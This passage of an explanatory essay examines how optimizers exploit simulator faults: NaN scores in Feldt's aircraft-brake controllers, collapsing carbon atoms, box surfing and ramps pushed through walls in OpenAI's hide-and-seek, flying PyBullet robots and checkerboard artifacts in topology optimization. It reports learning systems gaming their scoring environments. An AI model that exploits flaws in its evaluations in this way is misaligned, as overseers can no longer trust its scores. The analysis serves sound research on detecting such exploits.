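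Engineers usually choose a time step by trying smaller and smaller ones until the result stops changing. Zhang (2024), in *Simple ball drop, huge impact of time step*, recommends this to a user of the Chrono physics engine whose simulated ball bounced unphysically off a very stiff wall. Steps of 100, 50 and 30 microseconds were too long to capture the collision, which needed a step of about 10. This method works for that ball and wall, but an evolutionary search replaces the body after every test, so a step short enough for the first generation may be too long for a later one.

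It can also be hard to tell that a time step is too long. In one test, Otsubo and colleagues simulated compressing a packing of 192 spheres, for which they had calculated a maximum step of 2.31 microseconds. At 2.21 microseconds the simulation gave the correct peak strength. At 2.22 it still looked stable, but it underestimated the strength and no longer conserved energy. They caught the failure because they tracked all the energy going into and out of the packing, which a score for distance travelled doesn't measure.

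### The three patches

Lehman and colleagues report that Cheney's team increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum robot size, and adjusted the calculation of the time step to reduce penetration.

Damping takes energy out of each landing, so a bounce that used to gain energy can end up losing some. It doesn't prevent the penetration, and it also slows robots that walk legitimately. The right amount is partly a matter of taste. The VoxCAD user notes suggest a ground damping ratio of 0.04 "if you feel the robot is too energetic", and elsewhere list a value of 0.01. More damping can even make a simulation less stable. According to Abaqus' *Definition of the stability limit*, a page from the manual of a widely used engineering simulator, the longest stable step with damping is

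$$h_{\max} = \frac{2}{\omega_{\max}}\left(\sqrt{1+\xi^2} - \xi\right)$$

where $\xi$ is the damping as a fraction of the amount that just stops a part from oscillating. At $\xi = 1$, the limit is 41% of its undamped value. For the foot in the example above, it would drop from 2 milliseconds to 0.83. The formula applies to the method that Abaqus uses, and other integrators may behave differently.

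The larger minimum size prevented evolution from producing the bodies that received the longest time steps. However, it left the faulty rule in place for everything above the minimum and excluded any small robot that might have walked well. Of the three patches, only the new step calculation addressed the cause, though it made small robots take longer to simulate. Cheney's team seems to have applied all three together, and Lehman and colleagues don't report how much each contributed or whether any false energy remained.

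### The "Jitter" gait

Cheney and colleagues don't mention the exploit in their 2013 paper, presumably because they had patched the system before the published runs. They call one type of evolved gait the Jitter, or Bouncer. Neither account connects this gait to the vibrating robot, though the two could be the same.

The description of a Jitter doesn't match the exploit well. A Jitter has a long body, often made mainly of one muscle material, and moves forward by bouncing its often large back section up and down. The exploit needed a body of only a few cells. Muscles can also make a robot bounce without any error in the physics.

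However, the Jitter appeared only in conditions where Cheney and colleagues penalized the number of cubes, the number of connections between them or the amount of muscle. The penalty on cubes multiplied the distance by the fraction of the grid left empty, so a robot with 400 of the 1,000 possible cubes kept 60% of its score and one with five cubes kept 99.5%. This favours small bodies, as the original step rule did. Cheney and colleagues archived all their evolved robots, source code and settings, so anyone could rerun the Jitters with a much shorter step and see whether they still move.

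### One step for every body

Some later work on soft robots used the same time step for every design. *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (2019) used Voxelyze, the physics engine inside VoxCAD, and simulated each robot for 8,831 steps of 0.453 milliseconds. Its 1 cm cubes had a stiffness of about 100,000 newtons per metre. The VoxCAD user notes list the same material settings with a density of a million kilograms per cubic metre, about 50 times that of gold. If the robots had that density, each cube weighed 1 kg, and $kh^2/m$ was only about 0.02 for a floor as stiff as the cubes. Cubes as dense as water would have raised it to about 20, well above the stability limit of 4. The unrealistically high density therefore allows a longer stable time step.

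*Evolution Gym* (Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) also uses a fixed time step, 1/1,500 of a second, in its two-dimensional soft-robot simulator. The simulator uses a fourth-order Runge-Kutta integrator, but to save time it computes the contact forces once before each step and holds them constant during the step. These forces grow with the depth of penetration, so a foot can still sink into the floor during a step before the contact force adjusts, however accurate the integrator is for the rest of the body.

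Bhatia and colleagues also limit how violently a robot can move by having the simulator change a muscle's length gradually when the controller sets a new target. This favours long, smooth motions over short, abrupt ones. *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024), which uses the same simulator, restricts the controller to choosing a new action every fifth step, to limit fast vibrations that might make the simulation unstable.

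## An aircraft brake and a carbon cluster scored outside the range of their models

A shorter time step would have removed most of the soft robots' false energy, but some faults don't depend on the time step. In 1997, Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, evolved programs to control an aircraft brake. They scored almost perfectly because his simulator mishandled an abnormal number. When William Punch of Michigan State University searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point, where the formula for their energy wasn't valid.

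### Braking an aircraft with a cable

Some runways have a cable across them that can stop a landing aircraft. The aircraft's hook catches the cable, which pulls tape off two drums, and brakes on the drums slow the tape. In Feldt's system, a program set a new brake pressure after every 10 m of cable. It could measure how much cable had been pulled out and calculate the aircraft's speed from the drum, but it could not directly measure the aircraft's mass.

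Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, took most of the requirements from a US Air Force specification. Aircraft could weigh 4,000 to 25,000 kg and arrive at 30 to 100 m/s, with up to 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy. The program had to stop each one close to a target distance, and always before 335 m. The force in the cable or tape could not exceed 360 kilonewtons (kN), and the pilot could not experience more than 2.8 g. The force on the hook also had a limit that depended on the aircraft's mass and speed.

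No single braking force meets all these limits. Stopping the most energetic aircraft within 335 m takes an average force of 263 kN, which would slow the lightest aircraft at 6.7 g. A good program therefore has to infer the aircraft's mass from the motion of the drum.

Feldt used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. His programs were built from arithmetic operations and, in some runs, could also use sines, exponentials or if-statements. In the published experiment, each run evolved 1,000 programs for 200 generations and tested them on 25 simulated aircraft. The simulator's time step was 62.5 milliseconds, during which the fastest aircraft travelled 6.25 m. A program's score was the sum of its penalties for breaking the limits, so a perfect program scored zero. A program that let an aircraft pass the 335 m mark received 80% of the maximum penalty for that limit, plus up to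 another 20% depending on how fast the aircraft was still moving.

### Two accounts of the fault

According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately. The programs seemed to brake even heavy bombers very efficiently. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. In this account, the simulator miscalculated the force when the hook caught the cable. The programs produced forces so large that the stored number rolled over to zero, which the score counted as gentle braking. A real aircraft would have suffered an enormous jolt.

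Feldt's doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), describes the fault differently. In this account, a program could reach the goal without using any energy by returning NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero) at a particular point in the simulation. Soon every program in the population did this. Feldt then traced one simulated landing and easily spotted the fault. He mentions neither an overflow nor a force of zero.

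The two accounts also differ on the setting. Lehman and colleagues place the brake on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's own papers describe a runway. The runway is more plausible, since 335 m is about the length of an entire large carrier.

### Zero, infinity or NaN

Lehman and colleagues title the story "Floating Point Overflow Lands an Airplane". Computers usually store fractions and very large values as floating-point numbers. The standard 64-bit kind goes up to about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$, and any larger result becomes infinity, not zero. Integers typically roll over when they pass their maximum, like a car's odometer. With 32-bit integers, 65,536 times 65,536 gives exactly zero. Feldt's evolved programs used floating-point numbers, and his simulator was a Java version of an older C program. Floating-point numbers in Java don't roll over.

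This matters because the score has to compare each force with a limit. Suppose the code adds a penalty whenever the force in the cable is greater than 360,000 newtons:

| Force that reaches the check | Greater than 360,000? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Infinity | Yes | Yes |
| NaN | No | No |
| 0, after rolling over | No | No |

An infinite force would have earned a penalty, so an ordinary floating-point overflow can't explain the good scores. NaN avoids the penalty because every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with NaN is false. Almost any calculation that uses NaN also returns NaN. If the aircraft's position becomes NaN, it is not beyond 335 m, and if its speed becomes NaN, it is not greater than zero, so the aircraft appears to have stopped. Accepting a force only if it is at most 360,000, instead of penalizing it if it is greater, would have caught the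 problem.

The two accounts may describe the same fault. Infinity minus infinity gives NaN, so a program that produced enormous numbers could have ended up with NaN. If the simulator recorded the largest force so far and updated it only when a new force was greater, NaN would never have replaced the starting value, which was probably zero. Java also turns NaN into zero when converting it to an integer. These are guesses, because neither account gives the code. The thesis is probably the better guide to the mechanism, because Feldt wrote it about five years after the event, while the later account, which he co-wrote, appeared more than two decades after it. NaN also fits better with programs that used floating-point numbers.

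### How hard the task was after the repair

Feldt fixed the fault, checked the simulator for others and restarted the experiment. According to his thesis, this was the study he published in 1998, so the published results come from the repaired simulator.

For that study, Feldt ran the search 80 times over five days, with 16 different settings. He kept the best program from each run and tested it on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. These 80 controllers stayed within all the limits in 87.0% of the cases on average, ranging from 63.9% for the worst to 96.1% for the best.

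After the repair, even 200 generations did not produce a perfect controller, although the faulty simulator had given nearly perfect scores almost at once. The comparison is rough, because the early scores were penalties summed over a small set of aircraft, and neither account gives the numbers. The 87% also reflects the limits of this search. For instance, Feldt's programs could not store measurements for later use, and he thought such a memory might help them with light, fast aircraft. An engineer writing a controller by hand might have done better.

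The remaining failures make physical sense. Feldt's follow-up with 400 controllers, reported in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, mapped which aircraft caused problems. With light, fast aircraft, the programs often exceeded the 2.8 g limit, usually by only a little, probably because they didn't adjust enough for mass. With heavy, fast aircraft, some braked too weakly at first and ran out of runway. Some programs did better on one of these problems at the expense of the other. We wouldn't expect this pattern from programs that returned NaN, since their scores didn't depend on braking the aircraft. The pattern suggests that the controllers were now dealing with the intended problem, though it doesn't prove that the repaired simulator was free of faults.

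None of the 400 controllers exceeded the limit on cable force. Feldt suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. He may be right, since the two tapes share the load. But his simulator did not model the tape stretching, which makes a real aircraft oscillate as it slows down and could cause higher peak forces than in the simulation. An engineer would need to measure those peaks on a real system before choosing a weaker cable.

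### A single point of failure

Feldt wanted many different controllers because he was studying N-version programming, in which several separately developed programs do the same job and vote on the result. If one program makes a mistake, the others can outvote it. This works well only if the programs fail in different situations. Feldt formed all 120 possible teams of three from his ten best controllers and estimated how often each team's majority vote would fail. For 41 of the teams, the estimated failure rate was lower than that of the team's best member alone.

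Voting doesn't help if all the programs evolved in the same faulty simulator. Feldt warned that the evaluation environment, meaning the simulator and the score together, must be free of errors because it is "a single point of failure". When the faulty simulator rewarded NaN, the whole population evolved to return it, so a vote among those programs would also have returned NaN.

The 10,000 test cases might not have exposed the fault either. The same simulator ran them, and a controller failed a case only if one of the measured values exceeded its limit, which NaN never does. Extra test cases show how a controller handles more kinds of aircraft, but any fault in the simulator affects them too. Feldt found the fault because he knew the task was hard and didn't believe the scores. If the exploit had raised the success rate from 87% to 92%, he would have had much less reason to look.

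Feldt later tried to make use of the effect. His thesis presents WiseR, a program that searches for unusual tests of software while a programmer is writing it. WiseR favours tests whose results differ from earlier ones, and the programmer decides whether each result is correct. Feldt tried it on a short routine meant to find the largest item in a list, which he had deliberately written to skip the last item. WiseR found lists that exposed the error and also found that the routine crashed on an empty list. The routine was only a few lines long, and Feldt didn't compare WiseR with random testing, so it's hard to tell how much the search contributed. But WiseR is a more practical way to debug than the one Sims had found amusing, because it searches for strange results directly and a person checks them.

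### Carbon atoms at a single point

Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new carbon structures similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. Atoms tend to settle into low-energy arrangements, so the search looked for the arrangement with the lowest energy, as scored by the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. Lehman and colleagues report that the search found very low energies by placing all the atoms at the same point in space. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it.

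Lehman and colleagues don't say which model it was. The Buckingham potential, a common formula for the energy of two atoms that are not bonded to each other, shows how a respectable model can fail in this way. At a distance $r$, the energy is

$$V(r) = A e^{-Br} - \frac{C}{r^6}$$

The first term is the repulsion between atoms that get too close, and the second is a weak attraction at longer range. As $r$ approaches zero, the repulsion levels off at $A$, while the attraction grows without limit. The table uses rounded values typical of carbon atoms in neighbouring molecules: $A$ = 370,000, $B$ = 3.6 and $C$ = 2,400, with distances in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and energies in kilojoules per mole.

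| Distance (Å) | Energy (kJ/mol) |
|---|---|
| 3.9 | −0.39 |
| 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 2.0 | 239 |
| 1.0 | 7,700 |
| 0.78 | 11,700 |
| 0.5 | −92,000 |
| 0.1 | −2,400,000,000 |

The atoms should settle about 3.9 Å apart, where the energy is slightly negative. Pushing them closer together takes more and more energy until they are 0.78 Å apart. Below that distance the energy falls steeply, and at 0.5 Å the two atoms would hold together more than 250 times as strongly as an ordinary carbon–carbon bond.

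This doesn't matter in most simulations. At room temperature, an atom has a few kilojoules per mole of thermal energy, far too little to cross a barrier of 11,700. A simulation that starts with sensible distances and follows the atoms in small steps will stay on the correct side of the barrier, and so will a gradient method that takes small steps downhill. Physicists could use the formula for years and find that it agreed well with experiments.

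An evolutionary search can start on the other side of the barrier or jump across it. If it scatters 60 atoms at random in a cube 10 Å wide, roughly four out of five arrangements will contain at least one pair closer than 0.63 Å, the distance below which the energy is negative. Mutations can also move an atom that close to another. Selection then favours arrangements with the atoms even closer together. Sixty atoms form 1,770 pairs, and every pair that collapses lowers the total energy, so the best score comes from putting all the atoms at one point, where the energy is minus infinity in floating-point arithmetic.

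Lehman and colleagues class this case as a misspecified fitness function. They group it with an evolved lens system that performed twice as well as the designs previously thought to be the best, but included a lens more than 20 m thick. That lens met the formal specification, because the score set no limit on thickness. In the carbon case, the model's energy was wrong, because carbon atoms cannot share a point. If the model resembled the Buckingham potential, the error wasn't a numerical artifact, because a more precise calculation would give the same answer. That formula lacks the strong repulsion between real atoms at very short distances.

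The physicists changed the model so that atoms could no longer coincide. With the Buckingham potential, banning exact overlap would achieve very little, since two atoms 0.1 Å apart would still have far too low an energy. A proper repair would have to correct the energy at every distance shorter than the one where it peaks, for example by adding a repulsion that grows faster than $C/r^6$ as the atoms get closer.

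The physicists' patch, whatever it was, did not solve the problem. The next search again found very low energies, this time by breaking a different physical law, which Lehman and colleagues don't name. The physicists then ended the collaboration, so it is unknown whether further patches would have led to a usable model.

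## Hide-and-seek players, wall climbers and a flying humanoid

The energy formula in Punch's carbon search stayed the same until someone changed it, but when two teams learn by playing against each other, each team's task changes whenever the other improves. A simulator flaw that is useless early in training can therefore help a team win later. Researchers at OpenAI saw this happen in 2019 in a simulated game of hide-and-seek.

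### The game

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues built a hide-and-seek game in MuJoCo for *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. Each player was a sphere that could push itself horizontally, turn, grab the nearest object and lock objects in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

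A game lasted 240 moves. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. On each move after that, the hiders gained 1 point if they were all hidden and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score, so a team's total for a game lay between −144 and 144, apart from penalties for leaving the arena. Touching a box or a ramp earned no points.

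The players trained by reinforcement learning against copies of themselves. New strategies appeared after roughly these numbers of games:

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
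| 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to reach the shelters |
| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* and the others from Baker and colleagues. After 458 million games, the players had made about 110 billion moves. They played tens of thousands of games for every test of a creature in one of Sims's runs. According to Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019), training up to the final stage took three to four days on 16 GPUs and 4,000 CPUs.

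### Riding on boxes

Baker and colleagues expected the locked ramps to be the last stage, but about 270 million games later, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The researchers called this box surfing.

It worked because players moved by applying a force to themselves. On the floor, this force stands in for feet pushing against the ground, which is a reasonable shortcut for a sphere without legs. But players could apply the same force when they were off the floor, so a seeker on top of a box could grab it, push itself sideways and take the box with it.

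A short calculation shows what kind of fault this is. Let the player have mass $m$ and the box mass $M$, let $\mu$ be the coefficient of friction between box and floor, and let $g$ be the acceleration due to gravity. If the player applies a horizontal force $F$ to itself, and $F$ is large enough to overcome the friction, player and box accelerate together at

$$a = \frac{F}{M+m} - \mu g$$

A real person standing on a crate can't do this by pulling steadily on it, because the crate pulls back just as hard and the two forces cancel, but in the game the crate exerted no opposing force. The formula doesn't contain the time step, so a shorter step or a better integrator wouldn't change the surfers' speed. MuJoCo correctly computed the motion from a force that the designers had put in.

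So box surfing relied on a modelling choice, not a numerical artifact. Accounts of the experiment often blur this distinction. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about machine learning, calls surfing the exploitation of a bug in the physics simulator, although it also quotes OpenAI's explanation of the movement rule. The Sociable reproduces a tweet in which OpenAI announced that the players ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics". Baker and colleagues are more careful in their paper, listing surfing as an inaccuracy in the design of the environment, separately from inaccuracies in the physics. They also included surfing in their published results, as the fifth of six strategies. Allowing players to push themselves only while they touched the floor would probably have prevented it.

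An earlier surprise had even less to do with physics. Hiders sometimes grabbed a box and ran away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues write that the first versions of the arena had no boundary and the researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving. In the published version, players who left an 18-metre square received a reward of −10. The fault was in the rules, since a real hider with an endless field could use the same trick.

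### Ramps that left the arena

In the experiment's clearest contact error, hiders learned to push a ramp through a wall by driving it into a corner of the arena at just the right angle. Quanta Magazine described the simulator as preventing impossibilities such as players walking through walls, but the hiders had found an exception for ramps.

OpenAI's researchers blamed MuJoCo's contact physics without saying exactly what failed. One possible cause is the engine's soft contacts, which let a ramp pushed hard into a corner sink into both walls. Once a ramp is more than halfway through a wall, the shortest way out is through the far side, so a solver that separates objects along the shortest path would push the ramp out of the arena.

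The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, and seekers could still get onto them using a ramp that was locked at the edge. Pushing both ramps out of the arena would have helped the hiders a lot, because it would have prevented seekers from both climbing into shelters and surfing.

Yi Wu, one of the researchers, told Synced that they found such tricks by watching the trained players and then tried to fix the physics. He doesn't describe the fix or say how well it worked. Baker and colleagues also trained players in a simpler arena where ramps could not be locked, and penalized both teams there for taking an object outside. They don't explain this rule, but it would have discouraged players from pushing ramps through walls even if the contact error remained.

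The seekers had a ramp trick too. According to the captions from OpenAI's post, which Packt Hub reproduces, seekers who ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch themselves upward. The caption doesn't include an explanation. Running up a ramp turns horizontal speed into vertical speed, and a player can keep pushing itself on the way up, so a high launch doesn't require false energy. But a player squeezed between a ramp and a wall might also overlap with both and get thrown out, much as the floor threw Cheney's soft robots upward. Repeating the launch with a shorter time step would help distinguish these explanations.

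### How competition keeps the search going

A search on a fixed task tends to slow down once its candidates score well. But in hide-and-seek, one team gains only when the other loses, so each successful strategy pushes the losing team to change its own. Bowen Baker compared a new skill to a beneficial mutation in one species, which pressures all the others to adapt.

This pressure can make an unused flaw useful. If the movement rule was the same throughout training, surfing was possible from the first game. But riding a box to a shelter gained seekers little while they could drag a ramp there. Surfing became useful when the hiders started locking the ramps far away.

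Competition doesn't remove the flaw, however. The hiders responded to surfing by locking the boxes, and larger teams did this better, with teams of three locking 36% more boxes than single hiders. The movement rule didn't change, so someone who watched only the final games might have seen many locked boxes, little surfing and no sign of the cause. The seekers had no such response when the hiders pushed a ramp out of the arena, because the hiders could do this before the seekers were able to move.

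A trick with no good response may also end the contest early. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and made the games less varied, in two versions the hiders ran away carrying boxes as shields, and training never got past the second stage.

Exploits are also harder to detect from scores in a competitive game. Feldt became suspicious of his aircraft brake because its scores were too good for such a hard task. In hide-and-seek, an exploit shifts reward from one team to the other, as does any legitimate new skill. Baker and colleagues warn that reward alone is a poor guide to progress when teams compete. In their runs, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. The researchers also tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved, but surfing increased box movement only slightly, so they still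 had to watch the games.

OpenAI wrote in its post that players often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. The experiment supports this, although only the vanishing ramps are a clear failure of the engine.

### Robots that walked up walls

In the video game NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), released in finished form in 2005, robots evolve while someone is playing. Players can put walls around their robots to help them learn to get past obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls and over the top.

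The wiggle relied on a little-known bug in Torque, the game engine that NERO used. The developers closed the loophole, and the robots then learned to walk around walls. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the bug, so any explanation is a guess. Wiggling against a wall may have caused many small overlaps in quick succession, and the robot could have climbed if each correction pushed it slightly upward. The fault may also have been in some other part of the engine.

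Human players have little reason to wiggle against a wall, which may be why few developers knew about the bug. NERO's search also runs on players' computers, so if the developers had left the bug in, robots would probably have kept finding it after the release.

### Reports of flying robots

PyBullet is a free tool for simulating robots with the Bullet physics engine. On its forum, the user tingxfan, in *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, wrote that a humanoid they had trained by reinforcement learning had learned to fly, and linked to a video. Another user, francevezzi, reported the same problem with a four-legged robot that was supposed to learn to jump. The robot seemed to have learned to overcome gravity with its motors.

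As with Sims's jumpers, forces between the parts of a body can't lift the whole body. If the robots really flew rather than bounced off the ground, an error in the simulator must have given them upward momentum.

Erwin Coumans, who created Bullet, replied that the humanoid can have problems "if you are not careful". He listed several possible causes, including joints that hit their limits, forces or torques that are too large, and a time step that is too long. He suggested weaker torques and a shorter step. None of the users reported whether this helped, so the thread does not confirm a cause. The users also described the problem without providing measurements or code that others could check.

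A third user, LocknutBushing, wrote that a robot went flying whenever it started to fall over, and didn't mention any training. If the cause was the same, the fault can appear without an optimizer, and training just makes it more frequent when the fault increases the reward.

Exploiting the simulator obviously helped the jumping robot. The humanoid may have done it because of its training method, which tingxfan described as "curiosity-driven". Such methods add a reward for reaching situations that are unfamiliar or hard to predict. A failing simulator is likely to produce both, so a curiosity reward could favour a glitch even if the glitch didn't help with the robot's task. Feldt's WiseR was meant to look for strange results in order to find bugs, but a curiosity reward may lead a robot to them even if its trainer isn't looking for bugs.

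### A jittering robot tested on hardware

Unlike these players and robots, the simulated robot in *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) has a real counterpart to compare with. The team built a four-legged robot that weighs 1.2 kg and has two motors in each leg, and modeled it in MuJoCo. In early experiments, policies trained in simulation jittered the robot's feet by rapidly switching the motor commands between extremes. This moved the simulated robot forward and earned high rewards, but it did not move the real robot forward.

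Vibration can also move a real body, so someone watching only the simulation could reasonably have taken the jittering for an awkward but working gait.

Lupu and colleagues then used the exploit to test the simulator. They sent fast back-and-forth commands to the simulated motors and adjusted two settings, which control the softness and damping of MuJoCo's contacts, until the robot no longer slid across the floor. The contact model was therefore probably the main source of the false motion. They had already measured the friction of the real floor and chosen the integrator that MuJoCo's developers recommend, but those precautions apparently weren't enough. They also made the simulated motors respond more slowly, because the motor model could produce jerky motions.

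They don't report how fast the jittering policies moved or how much reward they earned, so the size of the error is unknown. The test also covers only one kind of motion, so a policy could still exploit the contacts without shaking all the legs quickly.

In a separate experiment, Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation, without varying the simulator's settings during training. They picked ten with simulated speeds between 13 and 23 cm/s and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but the one that was fastest of all 2,304 in simulation came only sixth of the ten on the real robot.

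This doesn't mean the winner was exploiting the contacts. The real robot drags its power and data cables, and dust from the floor can change the friction. Each policy also had only one ten-minute test. Still, a top scorer picked from so many is likely to drop somewhat in rank, because its simulated score is probably too high.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a failure caused by a gap in the data rather than a contact error. It examines neural networks that learn to predict a robot's motion from recordings and then serve as its simulator. The recordings contained no falls, so policies trained in the networks rarely encountered one. At most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes in the main networks ended in a fall, but the policies trained in them fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulator. The comparison did not include a real robot.

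### Robot hands that sink into objects

Contact errors may matter even more for robot hands, since a grasp depends entirely on contact. If simulated fingers can sink into an object, a policy might hold it in a way that no real hand could. Nobody knows how common this is, because researchers rarely measure it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the field, examines eight methods that train hands to imitate reference motions. Some check the reference motions for penetration, but none measures it in the trained policy's own motions. One is even presented as robust because it tolerates severe penetrations in the reference motions.

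Omnigrasp, also covered in the survey, reports a 94.6% success rate for grasping and openly omits any measure of penetration. Its grasps may be sound, but the success rate doesn't measure that. Contact errors can also lower a success rate. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* documents cases in which the engine throws out an object that the robot had already placed correctly. The survey recommends reporting the deepest penetration and the share of frames in which it exceeds 2 mm. A simulator already computes these overlaps to calculate contact forces, so recording them during a policy's test should take little extra computation.

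## Checkerboard structures that finite element analysis rates too stiff

Structural engineers also use simulators to search for designs, often for parts that stand still under a load, such as brackets and beams. In topology optimization, the engineer specifies the loads, the supports and a limited amount of material, and a program decides which small cells of the part should be solid. The car and aircraft industries now use the method widely. Without precautions, it often returns checkerboard patches of alternating solid and empty squares, which the simulator rates as very stiff. The solid squares touch only at their corners, so a real part built this way would have almost no stiffness.

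### How the program scores a part

Finite element analysis computes how a solid part deforms. It divides the part into small pieces, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. Inside each element, the program assumes that the displacement follows a simple formula, so the movement of the nodes determines the movement of everything between them. Adding up the forces from all the elements gives one large system of equations:

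$$\mathbf{K}\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{f}$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ contains the loads, $\mathbf{d}$ the unknown displacements of the nodes, and $\mathbf{K}$ the stiffness of the part. The usual score is the compliance, $C = \mathbf{f}^{\top}\mathbf{d}$, which is low for a stiff part because the loaded points hardly move.

Finite element analysis is usually accurate enough for engineering. In *STORX*, Mirzendehdel and Suresh (2026) analysed a gripper twice, once with about 4,000 elements on a regular grid and once with triangular elements. The largest displacements differed by 5% and the largest stresses by 8%.

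Trying every arrangement of solid and empty cells is impossible, since even 288 cells, half of them solid, allow about $10^{85}$ arrangements. The most common method instead gives each element a density $\rho_e$ between almost 0 and 1, and multiplies the stiffness of solid material by $\rho_e^p$. With the usual choice of $p = 3$, a half-dense element uses half the material but has only an eighth of the stiffness, which pushes the search towards fully solid or empty elements. The gradient is

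$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \rho_e} = -p\,\rho_e^{\,p-1}\,\mathbf{d}_e^{\top}\mathbf{k}_0\,\mathbf{d}_e$$

where $\mathbf{d}_e$ contains the displacements of the element's nodes and $\mathbf{k}_0$ is the stiffness of a solid element. The gradient gives the effect of adding a little material to each element, and one analysis provides it for all of them. The program moves material to where it helps most, analyses the new design and repeats.

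Gradient methods need far fewer tests than an evolutionary search. *On the usefulness of non-gradient approaches in topology optimization* (Sigmund, 2011) compared the two on a small beam fixed at one end. The gradient method reached a compliance of 64.18 after 60 analyses, while a published evolutionary method needed 15,730 to reach 64.25. Gradient methods still find the checkerboard easily, although a search that tries so few designs, none of them at random, might be expected to miss most faults in a simulator.

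### Why the analysis overrates a corner joint

In *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization* (1995), Díaz and Sigmund compared the computed stiffness of checkerboards with that of evenly spread material and concluded that the checkerboards' stiffness was artificially high. Jog and Haber also traced the patterns to the numerical method in 1996. Researchers had once thought that the checkerboards were some sort of optimal microstructure, according to *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998). This was a reasonable guess, because a structure generally gets stiffer when the same amount of material is arranged around more and finer holes.

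The most widely used elements in the field are squares or rectangles with a node at each corner. Inside such an element, the horizontal displacement $u$ has the form

$$u = a_0 + a_1x + a_2y + a_3xy$$

and the vertical displacement $v$ has the same form with its own four coefficients. Along an edge, either $x$ or $y$ is constant, so the displacement changes at a steady rate and straight edges stay straight.

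An element with no $x^2$ term in its displacements is too stiff in bending. When a beam bends, one side stretches and the other shrinks, which the element can represent by $u = cxy$. The beam also curves, which requires $v = -cx^2/2$. In a real beam, the shear from these two displacements cancels, since $\partial u/\partial y = cx$ and $\partial v/\partial x = -cx$. The element can't represent the curve, so it keeps a false shear of $cx$, and bending it takes extra energy. For a square element with a Poisson's ratio of 0.3 (a measure of how much a material narrows when stretched), the computed bending stiffness is 48% too high.

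The error is much larger at a corner joint. In a real checkerboard, all the force between two solid squares would pass through a single point, and the material around that point would deform severely. A four-node element can't deform just near one corner, because moving a corner node deforms the whole square. The analysis therefore treats a force at the corner as if the entire square carried it.

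The following calculation illustrates the size of the effect and is not taken from Díaz and Sigmund. Suppose a large checkerboard stretches evenly, with the same stress in every solid square. At each node, two solid squares meet corner to corner and exert equal and opposite forces on it, so the elements don't deform any further. Half the squares then resist with their full stiffness and the others with none, so the analysis gives the checkerboard half the stiffness of solid material in every direction.

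The table compares ways of using half the material in a flat sheet when the load pulls equally in both directions, again with a Poisson's ratio of 0.3:

| Arrangement | Stiffness compared with solid material |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard, one four-node element per square | 50% |
| Best that any real structure could reach | 26% |
| Even half density, as scored with p = 3 | 12.5% |
| Real checkerboard joined at points | 0% |

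The second row is the Hashin–Shtrikman bound, a theoretical maximum. Real parallel bars can reach 50% when the load pulls in only one direction, but they have no stiffness sideways, while the simulated checkerboard has 50% in both directions.

### A gradual path to the checkerboard

The search doesn't have to jump to a finished checkerboard. Start with an even density of one half, then raise every other square by $\delta$ and lower the rest by the same amount. The forces at the nodes still balance, so the computed stiffness, as a fraction of the solid's, is the average of the two kinds of square:

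$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\delta\right)^3 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\delta\right)^3\right] = \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{3}{2}\delta^2$$

Any difference between neighbours raises the stiffness, and larger differences raise it more, up to 50% at $\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}$. No barrier therefore separates an even density from the checkerboard, whereas in the carbon search an energy barrier could have kept a gradient method away from the faulty region if the model resembled the Buckingham potential.

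With $p = 1$, the average is one half for any $\delta$, so the checkerboard has no advantage. The rule that discourages half-dense elements therefore also rewards the checkerboard.

Unlike Sims's collision code, the analysis had no programming mistake. The program implemented the element formula and solved the equations correctly. The checkerboard is still a numerical artifact, because the calculated stiffness of the same material changes when the analysis uses smaller elements.

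### Refining the mesh

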